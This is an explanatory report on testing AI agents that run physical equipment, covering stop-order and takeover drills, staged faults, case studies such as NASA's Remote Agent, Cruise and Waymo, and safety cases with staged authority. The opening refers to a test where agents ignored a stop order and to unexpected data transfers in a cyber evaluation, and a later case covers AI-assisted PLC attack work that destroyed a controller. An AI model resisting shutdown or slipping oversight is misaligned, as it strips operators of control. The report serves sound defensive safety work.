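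Check Point set up the task so that the agent would start out undecided, and it tested one model on office work, so the percentages don't predict how agents in a plant would respond to a stop order. They do give engineers a reason to include one scripted agent that ignores the order, to see whether the others start again. The agents' own explanations wouldn't reliably show why any of them did.

For physical equipment, a drill also has to check the state of the equipment after the agents stop. Suppose one agent controls a reactor's heater and another its cooling pump. If both agents lose access at once, the heater may stay on at its last setting while the pump stops at the end of its current cycle. The reactor would then overheat even though both agents had stopped. The drill passes only if the fallback has taken over both the heater and the pump and the temperature remains within its limit.

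### How quickly people take over

Some recent interventions took far longer than many physical processes allow. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. That was fast enough to contain a software test, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm, but the tank in the example would overflow in 100 seconds.

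People who are actively controlling a machine can react much faster. The F-16's ground collision system leaves the recovery to the pilot until less than 1.5 seconds remain. But a pilot flying low is watching the ground, while a plant operator may not have looked at the agent's screen for an hour. Neither figure can replace measuring how quickly the plant's own operators react.

The operator has 30 seconds to respond, once detection, valve closure and the 20-second reserve are subtracted from the time the tank takes to overflow. If the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 15 to understand it and 20 to walk to the panel, the inlet closes at second 95. The tank doesn't overflow, but the takeover uses 15 seconds of the reserve and fails the 80-second test. A stop button on the operator's desk could save most of the walking time, and a clearer alarm might be quicker to notice and understand.

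Repeated drills can replace guesses about takeover time with a statistical limit. If an operator runs $n$ independent drills, the chance that all of them fall within the fastest 90% of takeovers is $0.9^n$, which drops below 5% at 29 drills. So if the slowest of 29 drills took 28 seconds, the plant can claim at 95% confidence that at least 90% of takeovers take no longer than that. The same claim about 99% of takeovers needs 299 drills. Few plants will run that many for one alarm, which is a good reason not to make a person the only protection against a fast hazard.

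The drills also have to resemble real conditions. Operators who know a test is coming will watch the screen, and the most experienced shift will probably do better than a new employee at four in the morning. A hardware-in-the-loop rig with the plant's real operator screens allows unannounced drills without disturbing production.

If the process has to continue after the operator presses the button to take over, they must run it by hand, perhaps for hours. Eurasia Review recommends practising essential work without the AI so that nobody hesitates to withdraw its authority. The drill should therefore last until the operator has returned the process to a stable condition, and engineers should repeat it often enough to notice when manual skills fade.

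### Faults too destructive to stage

Testers should not stage failures on real equipment that would cause the harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent. These include letting a tank of solvent overflow, driving a robot at full force into a person, starting a runaway reaction and cutting all cooling to a hot furnace. Testers also should not stage fires or floods on a working plant that would damage the agent, the controller and the interlock together.

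Engineers can often run a realistic test without creating the dangerous condition itself. With the reactor cold, they can feed the interlock a false high-temperature signal and check that the heater switches off. This tests the logic and the heater's switch, but not whether the temperature sensor responds quickly enough in a hot reactor. They can fill a tank with water in place of a hazardous liquid, but a thicker liquid may flow through the valve differently. They can use a force sensor in place of a person's hand, but the sensor doesn't pull away or get trapped.

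Emergency valves are also hard to test on a running process, because closing one completely may shut down the plant. Engineers often close the valve slightly and then reopen it. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it can close fully against the flow or that it seals. Engineers can measure full closure during a planned shutdown, but the flow and pressure may be lower then than in an emergency.

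For the remaining faults, the evidence has to come from hardware-in-the-loop tests, calculation or tests on separate, expendable parts. The test record should mark each fault as staged in full, staged with a substitute or only analysed. Otherwise, someone reading "cooling failure: passed" might assume that the engineers had turned off the cooling, when they had only disconnected a signal wire on a cold reactor.

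## Case reports from AI systems given control of equipment

Case reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test, but each covers a single system, and the system's owner often wrote it. Readers can compare the cases more easily by asking what the operators tested beforehand, which malfunctions they included, what the fallback was, and what happened.

### Staged faults on a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA put an AI program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft testing new technologies. The program used rules and a description of the spacecraft, both written by engineers rather than learned from data, to turn goals into plans, carry out the plans and diagnose faults. It still posed the same testing problem as a modern agent, because it could put together sequences of commands that nobody had checked.

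*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team tested Remote Agent. Most tests ran on simple simulators, some faster than real time. The team tried about 200 variations of the planner's starting state and goals, hundreds of likely failures, and 20 scenarios for the whole system. It fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. Six scenarios with faults on a more realistic simulator revealed no further bugs. On one of the testbeds with real flight hardware, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks, so it used these testbeds mainly to test normal operation and run a few safety checks.

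Ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. The program could still endanger the spacecraft in two ways, by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending bad commands. The team tested the resource risk by making Remote Agent run a script that used up those resources. To guard against bad commands, engineers reviewed records of test runs, and software checked the commands against flight rules.

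During the flight, the team simulated four faults that looked real to Remote Agent. It handled all of them, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

| Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| Electronics unit not working | Reactivated the unit |
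| Faulty sensor | Recognised that the sensor was at fault, not the device it measured |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to another set of thrusters |

Remote Agent had more trouble with a fault that nobody had staged. Less than a day after taking control, it failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. The rest of the program seemed to be working, so a check that only confirmed the software was running would probably have missed the problem. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the controllers collected information before stopping the experiment.

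The deadlock had never occurred in about 3,000 runs on Earth. If those runs had matched flight conditions, the $3/n$ rule would put its chance below 1 in 1,000 per run. Bad luck is possible, but a difference in conditions is more likely. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain that the deadlock needed very precise timing and that nobody had anticipated those conditions during testing. The spacecraft's file of target asteroids also differed from the one on the ground equipment, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one the team had rehearsed.

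Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the code. They used a model checker, which works through every order in which the parts of a program can run. It found five errors in a simplified model of the code, which took about 12 person-weeks to build and about one to check. But the check covered only some of Remote Agent's functions, and not the code that later failed. An engineer who finds an error of this kind should look for the same pattern in the rest of the code.

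The planner's tests had gaps too. They used turn times of at most 20 minutes, but some of the spacecraft's turns took over an hour. They also covered every pair of chosen settings, but one problem depended on three at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photographs and the length of a turn. Shortly before the flight, the team worked out 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure.

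Some known bugs were left unfixed. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten, because there was too little time to retest the program after each one. After the deadlock, the mission team also refused to install a repair that had been tested only briefly. They let Remote Agent fly a new six-hour scenario with the bug still in place, because a recurrence seemed unlikely and they had a procedure for dealing with one.

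During those six hours, other software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up, but its estimate of the spacecraft's state was then wrong. This error happened to be harmless. The experiment met all its objectives, but two unplanned software faults occurred in about 35 hours.

### Learned controllers in buildings and plants

Google moved to direct AI control of its data-centre cooling in steps. From 2016, a learned system recommended settings and operators decided whether to use them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sent settings to the cooling equipment every five minutes. The AI discarded low-confidence actions and those that broke its safety limits. The local control system then checked each command against its own limits.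 Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system switched automatically to a neutral state if the AI violated a safety constraint. In both cases, the site's conventional rules served as a backup.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but don't report any test results for them or how often the system had to fall back, so the published record is better evidence of energy savings than of safety.

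*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial of a similar algorithm at two other sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Over three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and the existing controller. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The schedule also gave the team regular practice in switching to the fallback. But the team left the two hours after each switch out of its analysis, so the savings figures don't show how smoothly the switches went.

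Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they checked the AI's predictions against recorded data. The existing controller nearly always chose the same settings, so the model had learned to predict energy use while ignoring the settings, which left it unable to choose between actions. A standard accuracy check missed this fault. The team caught it by changing one setting at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. These comparisons became their main test for deciding whether to deploy a new version.

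Writing down the limits was also difficult. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they couldn't list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted, and at times no permitted action remained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI handed control back to the existing controller when it had no safe action.

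Sensors drifted, jumped, stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults. Engineers found others only by watching the AI closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant. Switching to the fallback therefore also helped reveal faults nobody had listed.

The longest run among these cases comes from a chemical plant in Japan, where one distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner (then JSR, now ENEOS Materials) assigned this task to a reinforcement-learning controller.

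Before ENEOS put a reinforcement learning system in control of a chemical plant, the system was trained on a simulator and its choices were compared with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). When the AI took over, it worked within rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control.

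Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, through rain, snow and sudden temperature changes, and made only products that met the standard. The AI had controlled the column for almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would officially adopt it. A manager at ENEOS told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the AI had run for over four years without problems related to the model.

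If no failure occurred in the 35 days (840 hours), the $3/n$ rule supports a claim of less than one failure per 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four failure-free years, about 35,000 hours, would support less than one failure in 16 months. That's useful evidence for a controller whose mistakes would mostly spoil a product. It depends on the controller staying the same and on someone having recorded every failure, and maintenance shutdowns reduce the hours that count.

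Neither the 2022 account nor the one in Control Global reports how often an alarm, limit or interlock had to correct the AI. Four years could have passed without an accident whether an interlock never acted or acted every week. The 2022 account mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but no trial in which someone deliberately caused one.

Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control acid gas removal. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant cut its use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, by 10% to 15%. A detailed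 evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project.

### Planning a rover's route on Mars

In December 2025, the language model Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time if it heads for a boulder, so human checks have to come before the drive.

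Claude marked hazards on orbital images and produced a path with waypoints for the Perseverance rover. Before sending the resulting commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The stated aim was to check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, which is narrower than testing how the rover would cope with a broken wheel or a blocked camera. The rover also evaluated options for the path just ahead as it drove.

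The rover completed drives of 210 and 246 metres. Particle's *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude* mentions that engineers had adjusted the plans slightly, so the successes were the combined work of Claude, the engineers and the rover's own navigation. Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability. By the formula for failure-free trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The case is a good model for checking a plan when there's time to do so, but it doesn't show that Claude could safely drive the rover unsupervised.

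### A fallback that misread the scene

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) and causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent found that before the collision the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent also found that after the collision the taxi didn't detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The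 taxi's software therefore classified the crash as a side impact and moved the taxi towards the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Here the fallback did harm because it relied on the car's perception of the collision, which was wrong. An interlock that relies on the same faulty gauge as the agent has the same weakness.

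Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars might pull over when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of the car.

The car would have passed a test in which it had a collision and then pulled over on an empty road. To find this failure, testers would have had to include a collision, a person under the car and a wrong classification in the same test. More generally, testers need to inject faults into the fallback's input as it selects an action. Designers can also require positive evidence that the way is clear before a fallback moves anything. For a robot arm, that might mean holding still after an unexpected contact until a separate sensor or a person confirms that nobody is trapped, and then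 releasing the pressure slowly.

### Hundreds of cars asking for help

Staying still can also cause harm, especially when many machines do it together. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to as many as 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

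Waymo had planned for broken traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they can send a remote worker a request to confirm an uncertain decision. Waymo announced in November that its remote-assistance programme had passed an evaluation against industry best practice by TÜV SÜD, an outside inspection company, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

Waymo said in a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025) that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a reply. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that cars stalled in junctions, blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles.

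A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Suppose a fleet has $N$ cars, each car drives for an average of $T$ minutes before it needs help, and the staff can answer $c$ requests a minute. If requests arrive faster than that, the average wait settles at about

$$w=\frac{N}{c}-T$$

A hypothetical fleet has 600 cars and staff who can answer 10 requests a minute (these aren't Waymo's figures). On a normal day, each car needs help once in five hours, so the fleet makes about two requests a minute and waits are short. If a blackout makes each car need help after every 30 minutes of driving, the wait grows to $600/10-30=30$ minutes, and about half the fleet is stopped at any time. If staff could answer 15 requests a minute, the wait would fall to 10 minutes.

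Testing one car at one dark signal can't reveal this problem, because the car gets its answer immediately. A test has to include enough simultaneous requests to overload the staff, and it should reproduce the other disruptions the same event would cause. For instance, remote workers use live camera views, and the mobile network that carries them may have little spare capacity during a blackout.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is hard if the system treats every car as independent. One stopped taxi with flashing lights may be in a reasonably safe state, but a few hundred across a city are not, because they may block an ambulance.

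Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began updating the fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The update should reduce the number of requests, though only another large outage or a realistic simulation of one can confirm this.

Plants can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one hosted model controls two of the tanks from the time-budget example, and its connection fails while both are filling. An operator who takes 45 seconds to respond shuts the first inlet at second 95, just before the tank would overflow at second 100. If the operator then needs another 35 seconds to understand the second alarm, reach its panel and shut the second inlet, that inlet stays open until second 130 and its tank overflows. The plant would have passed a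 takeover drill on either tank alone if the only criterion had been avoiding an overflow. Operators should therefore also practise taking over when every agent fails at once.

### A controller that became unusable

In 2026, the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an attack from one WAGO programmable logic controller to another. This was laboratory research into attackers, so Claude was not responsible for a working process. Forescout reports that the adaptation succeeded, but that the researchers left the controller permanently unusable when they tried to extend the attack.

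The work needed a lot of guidance from specialists, and its last stage alone cost more than $500 in model usage fees. Forescout concluded that attackers would probably prefer easier methods for now. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* objects that the cost would hardly matter to a well-funded government.

The broken controller is as relevant as the attack to anyone testing an agent. Most fallbacks assume that the controller still works after the agent is stopped, but stopping the agent can't repair a controller it has already ruined, and a fallback that runs on that controller fails too. This is another reason to give an authorised agent no way to change the controller's software. Engineers should also keep a programmed spare and measure how long it takes to replace the controller.

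### Which cases become public

An early case report can leave out the failure. Cruise initially told some regulators that its taxi had stopped after hitting a woman, but not that it had then dragged her, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed and Fortune describes. Anyone relying on that account would have counted the crash as a successful emergency stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledges.

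The later investigation was far more thorough, but Cruise commissioned it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran it, had both Cruise and GM as clients, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS (Smith, 2024). The firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. The technical part was partly redacted, according to an independent analysis based on the published findings (Koopman, 2024). Outsiders could still use it to study the sequence of errors, which a short company statement wouldn't have allowed.

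Reports of success usually come from someone with an interest in the system. Google and Yokogawa described their own controllers, and Yokogawa sponsored the article in Control Global. The claim that the column ran without "model-related problems" depends on how the plant classified each problem. If a drifting gauge led the AI to make a bad adjustment, the plant might record it as a gauge problem. Remote Agent's developers also wrote about their own work, but published the bugs, the rejected repairs and the deadlock, which makes their account more useful to other engineers.

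Waymo's figure of 7,000 signals includes only successes, not the number of times cars stalled, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The cases here also involve very different equipment, so averaging their results would be meaningless.

Companies probably publish successful trials more often than failed ones. Suppose 100 plants try an AI controller, and it works in 70 of them. If companies publish 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see 42 successes and 3 failures, a success rate of 93% instead of the true 70%. These numbers are invented, but published reports will overstate the success rate whenever failures are less likely to be published than successes.

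Visibility also affects which failures are published. A robotaxi that blocks a street will be on social media within minutes, while a plant can quietly switch off a controller that keeps tripping an interlock. The published failures therefore come disproportionately from public roads, which doesn't mean that driverless cars fail more often than industrial controllers. Incident databases don't remove this bias, because a near miss in a factory would probably never reach them. *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, does cover an industrial device, but it is the one that Forescout broke in a laboratory.

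A single reliable report of a failure shows that it can happen, so operators can add that failure to their tests without waiting for more reports. Reports of success need more supporting data. Before relying on one, a buyer can ask the supplier for the operating hours of each software version, the number of handovers and interlock trips, and a list of every installation, including those where the customer turned the AI off.

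## From test results to permission to act

After testing an agent, a plant operator has to decide whether it may run the equipment, using many different results, some of which may conflict. Engineers in safety-critical industries often base such decisions on a structured argument called a safety case. It has three parts, which Fratrik and Nneji (2020) put as plain questions in a talk on mine automation. The claim answers "What does safe mean?", the argument answers "Why do we think it's safe?" and the evidence answers "Where's the data?" A useful safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat it. Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models are newer, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them nascent.

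### A safety case for one pump

Suppose an agent controls a pump that fills a water tank, choosing a speed between 40% and 70% of the maximum every ten minutes. A float switch near the rim cuts the pump's power directly. After the switch trips, the controller accepts no speeds from the agent for a year. The operator defines "acceptably safe" as no more than about one overflow caused by the agent in 50 years, and no other serious hazard.

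| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never receives a speed outside 40% to 70% | Proof of the controller's range check, and a trial with an out-of-range command | The agent can reach the pump's motor drive by another route |
| The agent causes at most one trip a year | Tests of the one-year ban on the real controller | Restarting the controller cancels the ban |
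| The switch stops the pump in time in at least 99% of trips | 299 staged trips on a rig without a failure, and stopping times measured on the plant | The installed switch has corroded |
| At most 1% of trips share a cause with a failure of the switch | Tracing of shared power, networks and staff, fault injection, and a red team with full control of the agent | Someone later connects the switch to the agent's network |
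| The agent can't create another serious hazard | Failure searches in simulation, red-teaming, maintenance records and case reports | Nobody considered the pump running dry |

The middle three claims give the overflow rate, by the formula for layers that share a cause:

$$1\times(0.01+0.99\times0.01)\approx 0.02\ \text{per year}$$

That is one overflow in about 50 years. The calculation doesn't include the agent's performance, because the ban limits the number of trips even if the agent is bad. The agent's test record indicates how long it is likely to stay in control of the equipment. The overflow rate depends heavily on the length of the ban. A three-month ban would allow about four trips a year, and the tank could then overflow about once every 13 years.

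If the operator needs all five claims to be true and is 95% confident in each, the overall confidence could be as low as 75%. Raising it to 95% would take 99% confidence in each claim, which for the switch means 459 staged trips instead of 299. For the last claim, nobody can justify a percentage. NASA (2016) reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in whole safety arguments and found little evidence that the results could be trusted. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which claim is weakest, but a single overall score would hide that.

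### UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS

Operators can borrow the structure from UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is usually called UL 4600 and is now in its third edition. Most of it lists things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It does not prescribe a design or a test. A similar list for pumps would probably have included running dry. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and leaves most of information security to other standards, so a plant that borrowed the format would have to add its own section on attacks.

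The University of York publishes two related methods. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the broader one and covers a whole autonomous system in eight stages. The current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026. Its main claim has two parts, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. For the pump, the second part might concern a storm that brings in more water than the agent has ever encountered. The operator would need evidence that something detects the storm and that the handover to the ordinary controller works.

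Version 1.1 mainly changed the verification stage. Engineers who rely on tests have to show that the system passed, that they ran enough tests, that the test platform was representative, and that the testing was trustworthy. Engineers who rely on a proof have to show that the proven property captures the safety requirement and that the model resembles the real system. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proofs with caution and only alongside testing. Their method stops at deployment, covers one system at a time, and assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

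York's other method, AMLAS, covers a machine-learning component within such a system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published Version 1 in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal account of the method, uses a road-sign detector as its worked example. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not on language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. For an agent built on a general-purpose model, the closest match is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which presents a whole-system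 argument designed for both narrow and general-purpose AI. None of these methods supplies the evidence, so an agent can have a well-organised safety case and still be badly tested.

### When results conflict

Suppose the float switch stopped the pump in time in 3,000 simulated emergencies and then failed once in ten trials on the plant. Engineers should trust the plant trials over the simulation. If the true failure chance were 1 in 1,000, ten trials would include a failure only about 1% of the time, so the simulator is probably wrong about something. Engineers have to find the faulty assumption, and any other simulated pass that relied on it should no longer count as a test.

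The plant trial takes priority unless someone can show that the trial itself was faulty, for example because a technician had left the switch disconnected. A later success isn't enough to show this, because a switch that fails half the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in three more attempts. Engineers should write down before the trial what would make it invalid, because after a failure people will be looking for a reason to discount it.

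A failure found in simulation still counts even if ten plant trials pass, because those trials probably never produced the same situation. Engineers can dismiss it once they have safely staged that situation and seen no failure, or traced the simulated failure to an error in the simulator.

If a trial contradicts a proof, the trial result takes precedence. The proof's model probably contains a false assumption, such as a wrong value for the pump's maximum flow, and the engineers redo the proof with the measured value.

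Suppose all 60 injected faults led to a safe response, but a red team still made the tank overflow. The team restarted the controller, which cancelled the ban, and then misled the agent repeatedly until a trip coincided with a stuck switch. The fault-injection figure remains valid for accidents, but the red team's result decides whether the agent gets permission, because it disproves the safety case's claim that the agent can cause only one trip a year.

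The operator might reply that no outsider could restart the controller. That could be a good answer, but it adds a claim to the safety case that needs its own evidence. Power cuts also restart controllers without any attacker. It would be better to store the ban in memory that survives a restart, then have the red team try again.

In all of these cases, the worse result stands until someone finds a specific cause and checks it. It would be a mistake to average a 100% pass rate in simulation and a 90% pass rate on the plant to get 95%.

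### Four stages of authority

Permission to act can be given in stages. ENEOS had its operators review the AI's recommendations for six months before the AI controlled a distillation column. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes tightening assurance step by step as people supervise naval camera systems less closely. The numbers below are examples for the pump, and an "unsafe" speed is one that would eventually bring the water up to the float switch.

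| Stage | Example entry condition | Evidence required | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in parallel, with no effect on the pump | No unsafe speed in 3,000 varied simulated decisions | Simulation, fault injection, and a check that the agent can only read data | The agent manages to write to the controller |
| Advice that an operator approves | No unsafe speed in 3,000 live decisions, or about three weeks | A log of the agent's choices, reviewed by someone outside the development team | The agent recommends one unsafe speed |
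| Automatic, within 5 percentage points of the ordinary controller's choice | No trip in 158,000 varied simulated decisions | The advice log, 299 staged trips, 29 takeover drills, and a red team with full control of the agent | The float switch trips, or a takeover drill exceeds its time limit |
| Automatic, from 40% to 70% | Three years without a trip in total, for example at 12 identical stations for three months | Operating records for one version of the agent, and new trials at both ends of the range | The float switch trips, or a measured flow or stopping time exceeds the assumed value |

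The entry conditions become stricter because the agent acts so often. Three thousand decisions without an unsafe one support the claim that the chance of an unsafe decision is below 1 in 1,000. At 144 decisions a day, that still allows up to about one unsafe speed a week. This may be tolerable while an operator checks each speed, but it is far too many for automatic control, where the operator wants less than one trip a year. The agent makes 52,560 decisions a year, so the operator needs about 158,000 simulated decisions without a trip, which take less than two days to run at one second each.

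During parallel running, the ordinary controller still runs the pump, so the agent never faces the results of its own choices. If the agent always picks a slightly high speed, each choice looks harmless because the ordinary controller keeps the water level steady. With the agent in charge, the level would slowly rise. Testers have to check for this in simulation, where the agent's choices take effect.

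Having the agent advise operators can fail as a test if they stop checking its advice. Someone who has approved 500 sensible speeds in a row may approve the next one without looking. The plant can measure this by occasionally inserting an unsafe speed, which the software blocks even if the operator approves it. If operators reject 29 out of 29 unsafe speeds, the plant can claim at 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. If they approve some, the advice log provides little more evidence than another few weeks of parallel running would.

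Success within narrow limits is also weak evidence that an agent will perform well within wider ones. If the agent may move only 5 points from the ordinary controller's choice, its results depend largely on that controller. The operator could widen the limits in several steps, each with its own simulations and trials. The float switch tests remain valid as long as they used the highest flow the pump can reach.

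The agent should move back a stage automatically and quickly, but move forward only when a person decides it can. After a trip, it returns to parallel running for at least the year of the ban. For lesser triggers, moving back one stage may be enough. The plant's stand-down drills should include these moves.

### What a change invalidates

A safety case describes one version of the system. Engineers should record which version of the model, prompt, tools and equipment each piece of evidence depends on. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct the assumptions after each change, often from memory.

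| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that usually stands |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Simulated and live decisions, red-team attacks on the agent | Tests of the range check, the ban and the float switch |
| New prompt | The same as for a new model | The same as for a new model |
| New tool | Red-team results, tracing of every route from the agent to the equipment | Stopping times, if the tool can't reach the pump or switch |
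| New level sensor for the agent | Fault injection, simulated and live decisions | Tests of the float switch, if it is separate |
| Larger pump | Stopping times, staged trips, the simulator's match with the plant, and every result that assumed the old flow | The logic of the range check |

The 158,000 simulated decisions take less than two days to run, so repeating them all, even after a one-word change to the prompt, is faster than debating which ones the change could have affected. Live trials take longer. If a supplier updated the model every month and each update required three weeks of parallel running, the agent would spend most of its time being tested instead of controlling equipment. The operator therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version, and can replay a standard set of situations every day to detect an unannounced change.

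How often an expensive test is repeated can depend on the risk. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority grades the risk of a proposed change, then plans its assessment to match. For the lowest grades, the initial look at the safety case may be enough. This is reasonable for replacing a pressure gauge with another of the same type, but harder to justify for an agent, because the grading assumes engineers can judge the risk of a change before testing it.

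The risk from small changes also accumulates. If each of 20 changes has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed serious fault, the chance of at least one is 18%. Periodic reassessment of the whole system can catch what the individual reviews missed. For the time between assessments, Fratrik and Nneji recommend indicators that show whether the safety case's assumptions are still true. For the pump, these might be its maximum flow, its stopping time, and how many speeds the range check rejects each month. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change as one sign of a poor safety culture.

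### Who should be independent

The agent's developers know it best, but they are also the least likely to notice their own blind spots. They can run tests, as long as someone else chooses some of the situations and judges the results. The red team needs the developers' documents, but its report should not need their approval. Whoever assesses the safety case should not have written it, and should not report to the manager who promised a start date. The person who grants the agent authority to act should be accountable for an overflow as well as for the energy the agent saves.

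UL 4600 requires a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages companies to use an outside firm. An employee may understand the plant better, but an outsider has less to lose by refusing approval, though a firm that wants repeat business also has some reason to approve. For a small pump, an engineer from another site may be enough. An agent that could injure people justifies an outside assessor with the right to see every test, including abandoned ones.

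The timing of independent assessment also matters, because an assessor who arrives only at the end may find that the float switch and the agent share a network cable, by which point separating them would mean rebuilding the control cabinet. Guidance from the CDC, the US public-health agency, provides for a preliminary independent assessment, an initial one and periodic follow-ups.

### Arguing for a decision already made

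The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, made this argument in a 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. A team asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away contrary evidence. A regulator who reads only the finished argument can adopt the same bias. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

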